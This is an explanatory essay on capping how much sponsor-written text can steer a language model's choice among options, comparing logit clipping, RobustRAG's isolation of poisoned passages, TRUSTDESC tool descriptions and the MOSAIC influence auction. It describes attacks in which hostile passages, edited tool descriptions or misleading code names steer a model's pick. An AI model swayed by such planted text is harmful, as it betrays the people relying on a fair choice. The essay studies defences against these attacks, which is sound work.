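Stricter privacy reduces quality. Vinod and colleagues used the MAUVE score to measure how closely generated medical notes resembled real ones. With seven reference documents, the score ranged from 66.9% at the strictest privacy setting to 72.0% at the loosest. Without any references it was 68.6%, so the documents did not help at the strictest setting. The method also needs B + 1 model runs for every token. As C shrinks, the output approaches what the model would have produced without the documents, rather than a random choice, which is an advantage for a tie-breaker.

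*Private PoEtry* (Romijnders, Derakhshani and colleagues, 2026) is a closer analogue because the model mostly picks one label from a short list. The researchers run the model once for each private example, clip the log-probabilities, add them up and sample from the result. This is a product of experts, since adding log-probabilities multiplies the probabilities. On a news task with eight examples and ε = 4, accuracy was 86.3%, compared with 87.5% without privacy and 65.4% without examples.

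That loss of accuracy is small, but the protection is weak, because at ε = 4 the exponential mechanism can still let one example shift the probability by as much as 0.76. At ε = 1, the cap is 0.245, but accuracy on an image-naming task with four examples fell from 89.0% to 35.1%, where guessing would have scored 20%. Running the examples separately without privacy noise gave 82.6%, so most of the loss came from limiting each example's influence. With 20 examples, accuracy recovered to 78.7%.

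The developers built all three systems for privacy and did not test them on text written to steer a choice. The cap on the logits holds mathematically for any text, but the idea that it could limit steering is an inference. Nobody seems to have measured how well a tie-breaker would decide under such a cap.

### Why the guarantee fades in long answers

These limits apply to each token, and a model that reasons before answering may generate hundreds. In the method of Li and colleagues, the total ε grows in proportion to the number of generated tokens. Vinod and colleagues use a different measure of privacy loss, ρ, which for L tokens is

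$$\rho = \frac{L\,C^2}{2B^2T^2}$$

ρ also limits the KL divergence, so the total variation distance is at most $\sqrt{\rho/2}$. With C/B = 0.5 and T = 1, this gives 0.25 for one token, 0.5 for four and 1 for 16, at which point the guarantee is empty. Keeping the limit at 0.25 over 500 tokens would require C/B to be about 0.022. Dong and colleagues' tighter accounting allows several times as many steps for the same loss, which still isn't enough for long reasoning.

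A tie-breaker may be able to avoid this problem, because only its final pick affects the stakeholders. The model could read the briefs and reason without limits. The program would then clip the logits of the final answer against those from a separate run without the briefs, which would keep the final probabilities within the cap regardless of the reasoning. Privacy systems can't use this method if they publish the whole text. This design is also untested, and clipping would probably discard much of the shift in probability even when the model's conclusion was well founded, because reasoning often ends in near certainty.

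### Keeping the texts apart

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, tested a related defence against hostile text. Their system, RobustRAG, is for models that answer questions using web passages, some of which an attacker may have written. It divides the passages into groups, runs the model on each group separately, and then combines the results. An attacker who controls one passage can therefore affect only one group.

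Without an attack, RobustRAG correctly answered 71% of a set of questions about current events, compared with 69% for an ordinary system. Xiang and colleagues proved that the answers to 38% of the questions would stay correct whatever the attacker wrote. The success rate of the attacks they ran fell from over 90% to about 10%. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) proves similar guarantees for tool choice, but against corrupted training data instead of text in the prompt.

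RobustRAG's guarantees are about correct answers, which a permitted set doesn't have, but its idea leads to a simple cap. If the model reads m briefs separately and a program averages the resulting probabilities, one brief can shift the average by at most 1/m. Drawing one brief at random and showing the model only that brief gives the same probabilities, so the group doesn't need access to logits, and the length of the reasoning doesn't matter. With four briefs, of which only D's has any effect, the sponsor's paragraph raises D's probability to 0.188.

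Neither averaging nor clipping limits the influence of the option's own description if the model reads it in every run, so the group has to control that influence in another way.

### Simpler safeguards

A lottery or a fixed order removes all steering through text but also ignores the context. A group can compromise by showing the model the stakeholders' text in only a random share of decisions. If that share is 24.5%, the text can't shift an option's probability by more than 0.245, which is also the cap from clipping with d = 0.5. Clipping protects better against a push for an unlikely option. For example, option D, with a baseline of 0.10, could gain at most 0.132 under clipping and 0.22 under random withholding.

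Averaging the probabilities over all option orders removes the advantage of being listed in a good position but doesn't limit how much a text can shift them. Taking the most common pick over many runs can strengthen the steering. With the sponsor's paragraph, D has the highest probability, 0.451, so it would win such a vote almost every time.

Another approach is to score the options without any text from the stakeholders. *TRUSTDESC* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for software tools by generating each description from the tool's code. The program extracts the relevant code, deletes the developer's comments, shortens long names and drafts a description. It then runs the tool on test tasks and removes any claims that fail. Across 52 tools, the new descriptions raised the rate of completed tasks by 4.3% on average and cost about \$0.013 each.

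The tool's author can still steer the model's choice through the code. Ye and colleagues simulated an attacker who put misleading names in the code and revised them over 15 rounds. The model picked the attacker's tool between 44.7% and 67.4% of the time, against a baseline of 50%, with no steady upward trend. The best round suggests a shift of about 17 percentage points, though picking the best of 15 probably inflates it. Editing the description directly gained about 42 points with GPT-4.1 in the tool experiments described earlier, but those used different tools and models.

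Most proposals have no source code to check. A group could ask for fixed facts, such as price and delivery date, or have a neutral person write the summaries. If a language model writes the summaries from the sponsors' documents, the sponsors can try to steer that model instead.

| Safeguard | Cap on the shift from briefs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery or fixed order | 0 | Ignores the context |
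| Averaging over option orders | None | Removes order effects only |
| No stakeholder text | 0 | Loses true information; facts or code can still steer |
| Text shown in a share λ of decisions | λ | Usually ignores the text |
| One of m briefs, drawn at random | 1/m | Ignores most briefs in each decision |
| Clipped logits | tanh(d/2T) | Needs access to logits; weakens good reasons too |

### Charging for influence

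A group could charge stakeholders for influence instead of limiting it. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) presents MOSAIC, an auction for advertisers who want to influence a model's reply. A model writes several candidate replies, and each advertiser reports how much each candidate is worth to them. The auction adds up the reported values for each candidate, divides the total by a constant τ, and samples a reply with a softmax that also favours replies to which the original model assigns high probability. It then charges each advertiser under a rule that makes honest reporting their best strategy, whatever the others do.

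The options in a permitted set would be the candidates. Suppose τ = 1, the model's baseline is used in place of the original model, and D's sponsor values D at 2 and every other option at 0. If the sponsor reports these values honestly, D's probability rises to 0.451, the same level the paragraph produced.

| Reported value of D | D's probability | Expected payment | Expected value after payment |
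|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.232 | 0.073 | 0.391 |
| 2 (true value) | 0.451 | 0.408 | 0.494 |
| 3 | 0.691 | 1.004 | 0.377 |

A sponsor that exaggerates pays more for the extra probability than that probability is worth to it. The payment under honest reporting, 0.408, equals the KL divergence calculated earlier for the paragraph. MOSAIC's formula for an advertiser's gain implies that the expected payment is always τ times KL(q‖p), where p is the distribution without that advertiser. Sponsors therefore pay according to how far they move the whole distribution.

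Soumalias and colleagues proved that honesty is optimal for advertisers in MOSAIC and tested other properties by running 50 queries with 25 random seeds each on Llama-2-7b, usually with two advertisers. With 20 candidate replies, the results came close to their estimate of the ideal distribution. They also showed that MOSAIC can't guarantee that every advertiser gains from taking part, although an advertiser who places no negative value on any candidate reply won't lose on average.

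Payments alone don't cap the shift, because a sponsor with more at stake can buy more probability. Limiting the reported values would cap it. If every report had to lie between 0 and 1, with τ = 1, no sponsor could shift the probability by more than 0.245. *The Exponential Mechanism for Social Welfare* (2012) combined the two ideas, adding payments to the exponential mechanism to make it exactly truthful while keeping it private.

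A procurement office might reasonably charge suppliers in this way. But if a group charged its members, the richest could buy the most influence over a choice that the members' equal votes had left open.
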